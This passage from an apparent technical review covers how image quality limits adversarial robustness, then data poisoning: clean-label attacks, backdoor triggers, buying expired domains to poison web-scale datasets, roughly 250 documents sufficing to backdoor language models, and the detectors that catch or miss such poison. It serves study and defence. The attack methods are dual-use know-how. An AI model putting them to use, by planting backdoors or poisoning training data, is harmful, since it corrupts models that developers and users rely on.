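A, α and β are constants fitted to the results. Larger networks shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E′, the floor. The new element is that B′ and E′ depend on image quality. For the floor,

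E′ = E × (1 + FID)^k

where E and k are fitted constants. Worse images therefore raise a limit that no amount of extra data can lower. The formula put the floor at 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and at 0.48 for perfect ones. It also predicted the losses on two of the synthetic datasets that the researchers had left out when fitting it. Quality affected the best use of computing power as well. With the worst images, most of any extra computation should go into a larger network, whereas with good ones it is better to divide it about equally between a larger network and more images.

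The researchers used the formula to choose a network size and trained the network on a mixture of synthetic and real images. It had 73.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8 out of 255, about three points above the previous record on that benchmark. A network trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7%. But the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computing power. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time.

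Part of the ceiling comes from flaws in the test images. Three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network, and were right about 64% of the time on average. If they had classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had removed any clear sign of the original class. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Such images are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because their true class has arguably changed. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

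The agreement between the two estimates is suggestive, but both are rough. The human sample was only three people, all of whom worked on the study, and the 90% figure is extrapolated from networks that never got above 74%. The evidence that better synthetic images help is much firmer, because the researchers deliberately varied FID and compared networks of the same size trained on the same number of images. That evidence is limited to adversarial training on small images, with realism measured by FID.

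### Training sets of billions of images

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing image models trained on much larger datasets, ranging from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet pictures with random colour changes, two kinds of geometric overlay and inserted objects, and used standard collections of corrupted and artistic images. The attack success rate was the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the change, averaged over the six categories.

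Across the models, the success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower it by about 13 points. However, the models with more data also tended to be larger, with a correlation of 0.59, so each figure includes some of the other's effect. A formula with both variables gives

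success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters)

For models of the same size, ten times as much data lowers the attack success rate by less than half a point. This smaller figure is the better guide to the effect of extra data alone, although data and model size are so strongly correlated that their effects are hard to separate precisely.

The most robust model was DINOv2-G, which attacks fooled only 10.3% of the time. It learned without labels from 142 million curated images. Two SigLIP models did nearly as well, but they learned from about 155 times as many images, which were collected from the web. The two-variable formula predicts an attack success rate of about 20% for a model with DINOv2-G's size and amount of data, so something else about the model accounts for the difference of about ten points. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute it to the curation. They also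 presume that lower-quality web data explains why most CLIP models did worse than their amount of data would suggest.

Better training data plausibly makes a classifier harder to fool, but nobody trained the same model on curated and uncurated versions of the same data. DINOv2 also differs from the other models in its training method, and Swinv2-L, trained on only 14 million images, had an attack success rate of 16.8%, which the researchers attribute partly to its design. The attacks also made visible changes to the images and did not use the models' gradients. A model that recognises a fox behind a pattern of coloured shapes may still fail against a gradient-based attack such as PGD that changes every pixel by 1%.

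### Why correct labels are not enough

The ear-and-fur classifier would still be vulnerable if its training set were unlimited, had no wrong labels or duplicates, and matched real animals exactly. Ordinary training would make it rely mostly on fur texture, because texture predicts the label. Confident learning would remove nothing, since fur texture, though a fragile feature, agrees with the label.

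Better data therefore improves robustness most when the training method also penalises fragile features, as adversarial training does. Such training needs many examples and works better when they are realistic and unambiguous. With ordinary training, the best-supported improvements are removing random label errors that the network would otherwise fit and using more detailed labels. Filtering fragile features out of the images, as Ilyas and colleagues did, also helps, but the filtering requires an adversarially trained network.

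## How many manipulated training examples does an attacker need?

Most of the wrong labels in the previous section were accidental. An attacker who designs every change to cause one particular mistake can do serious damage with far fewer manipulated examples.

### Poisoning as two nested problems

To plan a poisoning attack, the attacker has to predict what training will do with his examples. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes this as one optimisation problem inside another. If he wants the input x_t to get the wrong class y_adv, he has to

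choose D_p to minimise L(x_t, y_adv; θ*)

where θ* minimises Σ L(x, y; θ) over all the examples in D and D_p

D is the clean training set, D_p the set of poisoned examples, L the loss and θ the model's weights. The developer solves the inner problem by training the model as usual. Before that, the attacker has to solve the outer problem by finding poisoned examples that will make training produce weights he wants.

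A simple classifier shows how the two problems are related. Suppose it takes one reading of an animal and puts the boundary halfway between the class averages. The training set has 100 dogs with an average of 2 and 100 cats with an average of 6, so the boundary is at 4. The attacker wants a cat with a reading of 4.5 to be classified as a dog. Training only computes averages, so he can work out the result by hand. If readings can go up to 12, he needs 12 extra examples at 12, all labelled "dog". They raise the dogs' average to 3.07 and the boundary to 4.54. He would need 34 examples if he used ordinary cats labelled "dog" instead.

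No formula gives the result of training a deep network, and testing each candidate set of poisoned examples would take a full training run. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), early attacks were therefore limited to simple models, for which the attacker could calculate the result of training exactly. Later methods run a few steps of training, calculate how changes to the poisoned examples would affect the attacker's loss after those steps, and adjust the examples to reduce that loss. *MetaPoison* (2020) used an approximation of this kind to create correctly labelled images that poisoned deep networks the victim trained from scratch.

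### Correct labels, altered images

In clean-label poisoning, an attacker can make small changes to training images without changing their labels. For example, the attacker might alter some pictures of dogs, still labeled "dog", so that the trained network classifies one particular cat as a dog. According to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), such attacks usually alter less than 1% of the training images.

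Many of these attacks avoid the nested problem with a shortcut, which *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) describes. The attacker looks for changes δᵢ, none larger than ε, for which

Σ ∇L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) points in the same direction as ∇L(x_t, y_adv)

Both gradients are with respect to the weights. The left side is the update that the altered dog pictures will cause in training, and the right side is the update that would teach the network to call the chosen cat a dog. If the two match, the developer applies the attacker's update by training on correctly labelled pictures.

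The attack has little effect on clean accuracy because it changes the classifier's answer for only one or a few inputs. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) lists this among the defining features of such attacks. As in targeted evasion, the classifier can assign high confidence to the wrong class on the chosen input, because the attacker minimises the loss for that class.

### Why a backdoored classifier looks normal

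The linear cat-and-dog classifier shows how a backdoor like the one in BadNets stays hidden. Suppose the trigger is a yellow sticker and the classifier has one extra input s, which is 1 if the picture contains the sticker and 0 if it does not:

z = z_animal + w × s

The attacker adds pictures of cats with stickers, labelled "dog", and training lowers w to −12. A cat with z_animal = 2 and a sticker now gets a logit of −10, so the classifier labels it "dog" with over 99.99% confidence. In an ordinary test set, s is 0 for every picture, so w doesn't affect accuracy, confidence or expected calibration error (ECE). In a real network, the poisoned examples also shift other weights slightly, so the test results may change a little.

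Temperature scaling helps little here too, since even a temperature of 2 would leave the stickered cat at 99.3% "dog".

The confidence is so high because the trigger predicts the label in the poisoned training set. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) notes that relabelling the triggered examples can only raise the probability of the target class. Suppose the training set has 100 stickered cats that the attacker labelled "dog" and 5 that honest people labelled "cat". A classifier that reproduces these frequencies will give the next stickered cat a 95% probability of being a dog. Without those five pictures, the probability would be close to 100%. An attacker therefore does best with a trigger that rarely appears in clean data.

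In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared backdoors with randomly flipped labels. They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 MNIST digits. In one test they gave a share of the images random wrong labels, and in the other they added a small white square to the same share and labelled those images "0". They measured backdoor success as the share of non-zero test digits that the classifier labelled "0" after they added the square.

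| Classifier | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, 20% flipped labels | Accuracy, 20% backdoored | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| Random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy might notice the flipped labels in the two linear models but would have little reason to suspect a backdoor. On MNIST, the backdoor worked at least 98.5% of the time with 5% of the images poisoned, or 400 images. The study tested no smaller number, so the minimum may be much lower. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

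### Random and chosen errors

Clean accuracy can stay high despite many random label errors, because the errors don't favour any one wrong class. Suppose a training set has ten classes and 1,000 similar pictures of cats, half of them with wrong labels chosen at random. "Cat" then has 500 labels, and each of the other nine classes has about 56. A classifier that follows the most common label still gets every such picture right, but if it reproduces the label frequencies, it gives "cat" a probability of only 50% and is badly underconfident. A large network that memorises individual labels may instead be confident in the wrong ones.

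Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that developers have accepted a "quantity-over-quality tradeoff" because nobody can check billions of examples by hand and networks cope well with random noise. Noisy data can even improve performance on unfamiliar inputs. But a tiny amount of noise chosen by an attacker is enough to cause targeted mistakes. The attacker in the sticker example needed 100 wrong labels, however many correctly labelled cats without stickers the training set contained.

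For general damage, the poisoned share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the text used to train language models and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. The relative increase roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the results, and both changed with model size and training time. If a were 0.5, for example, cutting the corrupted share to a hundredth would cut the damage to a tenth. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to keep up with the size of the training set. It is much less clear that an attacker with a backdoor has to.

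### Buying part of a dataset

The attacker also has to get the examples into the training set. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, an attacker can buy it and put different pictures at the same addresses. Developers who download the dataset after that get the attacker's pictures instead of the ones the dataset's creators saw.

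Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. That is roughly 40,000 of the 400 million images in LAION-400M, or 70,000 of the 700 million in COYO-700M. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of each of the ten datasets they examined, and at least 0.79% of the most vulnerable one. Older datasets were cheaper to poison because more of the domains hosting their images had expired.

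The attacker can change only the pictures, not the captions, but he can look for domains whose captions suit his purpose. If he wants a certain face to be recognised as "bank manager", he can buy domains that host pictures with that caption and replace them with pictures of the face.

These prices are for the datasets as they were in 2022. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and they told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the weakness. The maintainers of six then adopted the recommended check, which compares a digital fingerprint of each downloaded picture with that of the original. The check also rejects harmlessly resized or compressed pictures.

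### Image-and-text models

CLIP and similar models learn from captioned images, so an attacker can poison them with mismatched pairs. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) describes the usual method. The attacker takes captions that mention the wrong class from the training set, or builds them from standard phrases, and pairs them with the image he wants misclassified. To create a backdoor, he pairs them with many different images that all contain the same patch.

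Carlini and Terzis tested both attacks in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021). They trained CLIP-style models on datasets of 3 million and 15 million captioned images, and poisoning did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy on ordinary images. Carlini and colleagues later cited this work as evidence that poisoning 0.01% of a dataset is often enough, and that some attacks work at 0.001%. In the smaller dataset, that would be 300 and 30 image-caption pairs. In principle, then, $60 would have bought far more pictures than such an attack needs, but Carlini and Terzis assumed that the attacker also controls the captions.

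Newer attacks choose the captions more carefully. On the same set of 3 million images, *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports that its targeted attack succeeded 95.83% of the time, compared with 62.50% for an earlier method. Accuracy on clean inputs was 32.23%, compared with 33.43% without poisoning. The two success rates match 23 and 15 successes out of 24, so the number of targets may have been small.

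### About 250 documents

Researchers long assumed that bigger datasets were harder to poison, because an attacker who needs a fixed share of the training set must manipulate more examples as the set grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. A language model uses softmax to choose the next token (a word or part of one) from a fixed vocabulary, so its training resembles that of a classifier with very many classes.

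The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. A successful backdoor makes the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 manipulated documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model but 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

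Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. One made a partly trained model switch from English to German. Its success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though their share varied from 0.1% to 5%. Another made a chat model comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

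The linear cat-and-dog classifier suggests why the number of manipulated examples can matter more than their share of the training set. Each training picture changes the weight w in proportion to s, so a picture without a sticker (s = 0) doesn't change w. Suppose a cat starts with a logit of 2, each training step uses one picture with a learning rate of 0.5, and only w changes. About 50 stickered cats labelled "dog" then lower a stickered cat's logit to −3, or 95% confidence in "dog". The attacker needs the same number whether the training set also contains a thousand clean pictures or a billion.

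The same weights in a deep network affect several behaviors, so training on clean data can gradually erode a backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw this when they continued training on clean text alone. They also found that a model needed more poisoned examples when many were in the same batch, the group of examples used for one update. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned examples to learn the backdoor.

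### Tests and limits from 2026

Later studies support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, but they disagree on how many an attacker needs. *SilentCall* (2026) and *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) both planted backdoors during fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) planted one in the initial training data, then trained the model further to become an assistant that can carry out commands.

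| Study | Model and stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion parameters, initial training | 250 worked, 100 failed |
| *Homeopathic Learning* | 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning | About 500 needed, 400 failed |
| *SilentCall* | 4 billion parameters, fine-tuning | None worked below 750; success common from about 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion parameters, initial training followed by clean training | 2,500 worked on 1.4% of prompts |

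*SilentCall* covers 161 training runs and counts a backdoor as installed only if it works at least 90% of the time. In one setting, 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the data, and any smaller number failed however little clean data there was. This is good evidence that raising the proportion of poisoned data cannot make up for having too few poisoned examples. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the runs are weaker evidence about very large datasets.

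*Homeopathic Learning* found that the minimum number of poisoned examples depends on the training setup. Its figure of about 500 applies to batches of 128 examples. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the backdoor once the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the backdoor's highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. As a developer adds clean data, the success rate may also rise before it falls.

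The result from Hu and colleagues is the most serious limit. Their attack had to survive a long period of clean training and cause a harmful action. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times Souly and colleagues' number, it succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, 200 times the share those documents made up, the same model's rate was 20.0%. The exact figures are unreliable, because the smaller of the two lowest shares tested gave the higher success rate, and each result came from a single run.

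The type of trigger mattered at least as much as the amount of poisoned data. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, one trigger made of rare characters worked on an average of 10.5% of prompts across three runs, and another made of ordinary text worked on 92.7%. The success rate also rose with model size, so results from a 4-billion-parameter model may understate the risk for larger ones.

Getting 250 documents into a training set can take far more than 250 attempts. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who posts comments on websites at random. The researchers estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would get through web crawling and filtering, so placing 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Later training on clean data also weakened the effect of such comments. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model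 whose training text was 0.1% poisoned, the poison raised the model's preference for a chosen brand by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning.

Theory partly explains why the numbers are so small. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a single artificial neuron and calculates how strong a trigger must be when a share π of the data contains it. The required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2) if the neuron cannot learn new features and to π^(−1/4) if it can. If the same poisoned examples are mixed into 20 times as much data, the trigger must therefore be about 4.5 times as strong when features are fixed, but only 2.1 times as strong when they are learned. In another simplified model, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) shows that raising the poisoned share can weaken the response to a trigger that is already strong.

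If an attacker needs few examples to plant a backdoor, a defender also needs few to learn what sets it off. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender with full access to a model can reconstruct the rule that sets off its backdoor by repeating the attacker's training procedure on as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The proof assumes that the attacker passed on the rule only through the labels of the attacker's examples. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor, though finding these may be the main difficulty.

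### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

These experiments all attacked ordinary training methods. A better method might tolerate more poisoned examples, but *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit for even the best one. Suppose the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify a certain input reliably. The conjecture is that no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. With more than that, an attacker could reduce accuracy on that input to the level of guessing.

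Intuitively, a learner that needs n clean examples cannot count on getting them from a random draw if an attacker has poisoned N/n of the N training examples. A draw of n examples then contains one poisoned example on average.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for some cases, including one in which the learner can only memorise, because the label of one input gives no information about the labels of the others. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, all equally common. The learner needs about 1,000 examples to have a good chance of seeing any particular input. In a training set of 1,000,000 examples, each input appears about 1,000 times. An attacker who changes the labels on all the copies of one input controls the learner's answer for that input, and no defence can help because no correct evidence is left. If there were only 100 possible inputs, the attacker would have to change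 about 10,000 copies.

| Training set, N | Clean examples needed, n | Limit on poisoned examples, N/n | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Order of 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Order of 10,000 | 1% |

The conjecture includes the words "order of" because it leaves out a constant factor that nobody knows for real tasks. Even in the memorising example, changing half of the 1,000 copies to a single wrong label would create a tie. The true limit in the first row might be 200 or 5,000. Researchers also don't know n for most real tasks, and it varies from one input to another. For instance, a handwritten 1 is easier to learn than an 8, so it should take more poisoned examples to make a classifier misread a 1.

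Wang and colleagues also proved the conjecture for classes with normally distributed inputs, but not in general. If it is true, a good defence can tolerate more poisoned examples when the task can be learned from fewer examples. Methods that train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by majority vote would then come within a constant factor of the most poisoning any defence can tolerate, provided each model learns efficiently enough.

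Souly and colleagues' results are consistent with the conjecture, even though the limit N/n grows with the training set and 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. Under the conjecture, every defence fails above the limit, but ordinary training can also fail below it. Souly and colleagues' largest training set was as long as about 155 million of their poisoned documents. If n were 1,000, the limit would be on the order of 155,000 documents, far above the 250 at which ordinary training failed. Only a defence that tolerates far more than N/n poisoned documents would contradict the conjecture.

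The value of n may also be very large for inputs that contain a trigger. Suppose one clean picture in 10 million has a yellow sticker, and nothing else in the data teaches a learner to ignore stickers. The learner would need about 10 million clean pictures to get one with a sticker. In a training set of 100 million, N/n is then about 10, which is the number of clean pictures with stickers. Adding a billion clean pictures without stickers would leave N/n at 10. A learner that could infer from other pictures that stickers don't matter would need fewer examples and could tolerate more poisoned ones.

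## Do data-quality checks remove manipulated examples?

Many developers check their training data for blurred pictures, duplicates, wrong labels and unreadable text. These checks can miss an attacker's examples even when they would catch the same number of accidental errors, because the attacker's examples all train the model to make the same mistake.

Confident learning, which uses a classifier's own probabilities to find label errors, can miss manipulated examples. Suppose a training set contains 100 cats with yellow stickers, all labelled "dog", and the developer splits the data into five parts. The classifier that scores each part is trained on the other four, which contain about 80 of the stickered cats. It has learned to associate the sticker with "dog", so it gives "dog" a high probability for the remaining 20, and confident learning keeps them. If the wrong labels were on ordinary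 cats, the classifier would have learned from thousands of correctly labelled cats to give "cat" a high probability, and the method would flag most of the errors.

Checks designed to detect attacks therefore look for other signs, such as a group of pictures within one class that the model processes differently from the rest.

### Removing outliers

The simplest of these checks removes examples that are unusual for their class:

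1. The developer computes the average and standard deviation of each class.
2. He measures how far each example is from its class average.
3. He removes those beyond a limit, such as three standard deviations, and trains on the rest.

In the previous section, an attacker shifted a classifier's boundary by adding 12 examples with a reading of 12 to a class of 100 dogs that averaged 2. Suppose the genuine dogs have a standard deviation of 1. A limit three standard deviations above their mean would be 5, which would remove all 12 added examples. But the developer has only the poisoned data, where the mean is 3.07 and the standard deviation is 3.23, so he sets the limit at 12.8 and removes nothing. Using statistics that extreme values barely affect, such as the median, reduces this problem.

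Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang argued that an attacker who expects an outlier check can keep the poison inside the normal range, so even a correct limit may not stop the attack. In the example, 51 false dogs with a reading of 5 would shift the boundary as far as the original 12 did. The attacker would need about four times as many false examples, but the attack would still work. An input with thousands of features gives the attacker more room than a single reading, because many shifts within the normal range can add up.

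### Looking for a hidden group inside a class

A small sticker hardly changes a picture's average brightness or colour, but a network that has learned the backdoor responds to it strongly. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both use this response. In both methods, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the activity h of a late layer for every picture.

For spectral signatures, he then works through each class:

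1. He subtracts the class average μ from each picture's activity.
2. He finds the direction v along which the class varies most.
3. He gives each picture the score ((h − μ) · v)².
4. He removes the pictures with the highest scores and trains a new network.

Suppose a class contains 95 dogs and 5 stickered cats labelled "dog". Without the sticker, the activity has a variance of 1 in every direction. The sticker adds 10 to the activity in one direction, which raises the variance there to 5.75, so v points in that direction. A stickered cat scores about 90 and a typical dog about 1.

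If the sticker added only 3, the variance in its direction would be 1.43. If the dogs' poses also had a variance of 2 in another direction, v would point in the pose direction instead. The defender would then throw out dogs in unusual poses and keep most of the stickered cats. SPECTRE, a later method, reduces this problem by estimating the ordinary variation in a way that resists outliers and rescaling it to be equal in every direction.

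Activation clustering divides the pictures in each class into two groups, based on the activity they produce in the classifier, and flags the smaller group. The algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each picture to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. This procedure can divide any class, so a clean class may lose a group of good pictures.

### The same detector against different attacks

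These methods work much better against some attacks than others. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 detectors against ten backdoor attacks on versions of CIFAR-10 with one large class and nine smaller ones. The table gives the share of poisoned pictures that each of four detectors found. SIG and Narcissus, unlike BadNets, leave the labels correct. SIG adds a faint wave pattern to the pictures, and Narcissus adds an optimised pattern.

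| Detector | BadNets, largest class 2 times the smallest | SIG, 2 times | Narcissus, 2 times | BadNets, 100 times | SIG, 100 times | Narcissus, 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 55.6% | 62.1% | 8.3% | 29.7% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Activation clustering | 56.1% | 66.7% | 3.6% | 39.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ASSET | 53.3% | 62.2% | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| RPP | 96.7% | 93.0% | 95.6% | 100.0% | 73.9% | 67.4% |

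With the smaller imbalance, spectral signatures flagged 8.3% of the Narcissus poison and 7.7% of the clean pictures, which is hardly better than removing pictures at random. Activation clustering flagged 3.6% of the poison and 21.6% of the clean pictures, so removing the flagged pictures raised the share of poison in the data.

RPP, the detector that Lin and colleagues propose, looks at one picture at a time. It adds random noise to the picture and measures how much the probabilities change:

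(1/J) × Σ (largest change in any class's probability)

where J is the number of noisy copies, three in these experiments. Noise might lower an ordinary cat's top probability from 90% to 60%, while a stickered cat stays at 99% "dog" because the trigger still dominates. The defender measures the same quantity on 100 clean pictures and flags any training picture that is steadier than about 95% of them.

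A theorem limits the share of clean pictures that RPP flags to α + 1/(n + 1), where α is the chosen error rate and n is the number of clean reference pictures. With α = 5% and n = 100, the limit is 6.0%. The measured shares, however, ranged from 3.2% to 24.7% even with the smaller imbalance. The theorem assumes that the reference pictures behave like the clean training pictures, but the network may be steadier on pictures it has trained on.

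Even a low rate of false alarms means discarding many clean pictures, because few pictures are poisoned. Suppose 500 of 50,000 training pictures are poisoned, and a detector finds 96.7% of them but also flags 3.2% of the clean ones. It removes about 484 poisoned pictures and 1,584 clean ones.

Severe class imbalance weakened most of the detectors. Many rely on class averages or groupings, which are unreliable for a class with few pictures. RPP relies on them less, but against an attacker who knew its scoring rule, its detection rate fell from 99.7% on balanced data to 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest.

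The same detector can also perform very differently against the same attack in another experiment. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) found that activation clustering cut the success rate of Narcissus on CIFAR-10 from 91.2% to 4.3%, although it had found almost none of the Narcissus poison in the *RPP* test. It also lowered clean accuracy by five points. Against a patch attack called Wicked-BadNets, it cut the success rate only from 89.7% to 89.2%. A developer therefore can't assume that a detection rate published for one experiment will hold in another.

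### Auditing labels

An attacker can plant some backdoors by changing only the labels of training pictures. The FLIP attack does this by choosing labels that steer training towards the backdoor. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced it on CIFAR-10 by changing 1,500 of 50,000 labels. The trained network classified 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about three points.

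A natural check is to compare each picture's label with those of similar pictures:

d = (number of the k nearest neighbours with a different label) / k

If 18 of a picture's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label, then d, the fraction of neighbours with a different label, is 0.9 and the picture's label looks doubtful. The result depends on how the defender measures similarity. If the defender uses the activations of a network trained on the suspect labels, that network has already learned to place the mislabelled pictures near others with the same label, which lowers d.

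Dey and Islam measured this by keeping the check fixed and changing only the network that supplied the features. They used AUROC, the chance that the check ranks a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In an attack that relabeled dogs as cats, the check scored 0.546 with features from the poisoned network and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, which had never seen the labels. It scored 0.995 with features from the same network design trained on clean labels, so the design did not cause the low score.

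They then removed suspicious pictures and retrained the classifier. Their best audit in these tests compared each picture's DINOv2 features with the average for every class and flagged the picture if another class matched better than its labelled one.

| Attack and defence | Pictures removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
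| Truck to deer, class-average audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, class-average audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

A network trained on entirely clean labels also mistook 6.1% of the triggered dogs for cats, so ordinary error leaves about 18 percentage points of the post-audit success rate unexplained.

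The audit would discard 69 correctly labelled pictures to catch 90% of the wrong labels in the truck attack. SPECTRE would discard 8,555, activation clustering 8,630 and spectral signatures 11,145. Removing the pictures with the highest training loss, a standard way to find accidental label errors, would discard 14,382. The older methods have to search every class, and SPECTRE became far more efficient on the dog attack when the researchers specified which class contained the poison.

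DINOv2 features don't help every detector. Activation clustering doesn't use labels and instead detects the separate group that a network forms once it has learned the backdoor. In the dog attack, activation clustering's AUROC on the class containing the poison fell from 0.903 with the poisoned network's features to 0.122 with DINOv2's, far worse than guessing.

A good detection score does not guarantee a safe model either. In the dog attack, confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average audit, 0.959 against 0.951. But when the researchers used each method to remove the same number of pictures and then retrained the model, the backdoor worked 67.3% of the time after confident learning and 25.7% after the audit. AUROC measures the whole ranking, but the defender removes only the top-ranked pictures, and confident learning had placed fewer of the wrongly labeled pictures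 there.

The class-average audit also found only 1.4% of the wrong labels when the attacker knew about it and chose labels to evade it. The neighbour check, which had done worse in the ordinary tests, found 58.5% of those labels, but the attacker was not trying to evade it. All these results come from one dataset and one kind of trigger, so they are better evidence about the choice of features than about the success rate a developer should expect.

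### Starting from a few verified examples

A developer who has already confirmed some poisoned examples can search for similar ones. Han and colleagues gave their method, SAGE, 20 verified clean pictures and 2 verified poisoned ones. It compares every other training picture with these 22 and estimates the probability that it is poisoned:

g = Σ exp(τ × sⱼ) × gⱼ / Σ exp(τ × sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the picture's similarity to verified picture j, and gⱼ is 1 if picture j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ sets how strongly the closest matches count. If τ is 10 and a picture has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones, its score g is 67%. SAGE removes pictures that score at least 50%.

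The features come from a network trained on CIFAR-100. SAGE does not train anything on the 22 verified pictures, because a classifier trained on so few examples would memorise them.

In tests on CIFAR-10, the attackers altered 500 correctly labelled training pictures to make the classifier misclassify one chosen picture. A defence called SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 in every setting and removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the training set. Between 35% and 51% of the removed pictures were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. In one setting, another defence called EPIC also reached 5%, but it removed about 20,200 pictures, compared with 900 for SAGE.

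SAGE was weaker against backdoors, which still worked between 13% and 46% of the time. It found only about half of the poisoned examples in Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class image dataset, although attack success there fell from 30% to 10%.

Finding the two poisoned pictures may be the hard part. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned pictures whose labels were correct. In the experiments, the verified poisoned pictures also came from the attack that SAGE was searching for, so the results give little reason to expect it to find an unrelated attack. The method is therefore best suited to cleaning up after an investigation has uncovered part of an attack.

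### Filters for web text

Developers of language models filter web pages before training, mostly with simple rules and classifiers that rate quality. These filters can remove badly written poisoned text. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) inserted optimised text into training data so that a language model would give a secret response to a secret prompt. The poisoned passages were mostly strings of unconnected words, and an NVIDIA quality classifier rated all of them low. The researchers had not tried to make the passages look natural, so the result does not show that the classifier would catch fluent poisoned text.

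In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested fluent text and code from Poison Fountain, a service that website owners can use to feed false material to AI companies' crawlers. Three researchers examined 164 of its code samples and found defects such as broken logic or misused functions in 66.5% of them. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed the filters used for StarCoder2, an open code model, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Among the examined samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, so the filters barely changed the defect rate.

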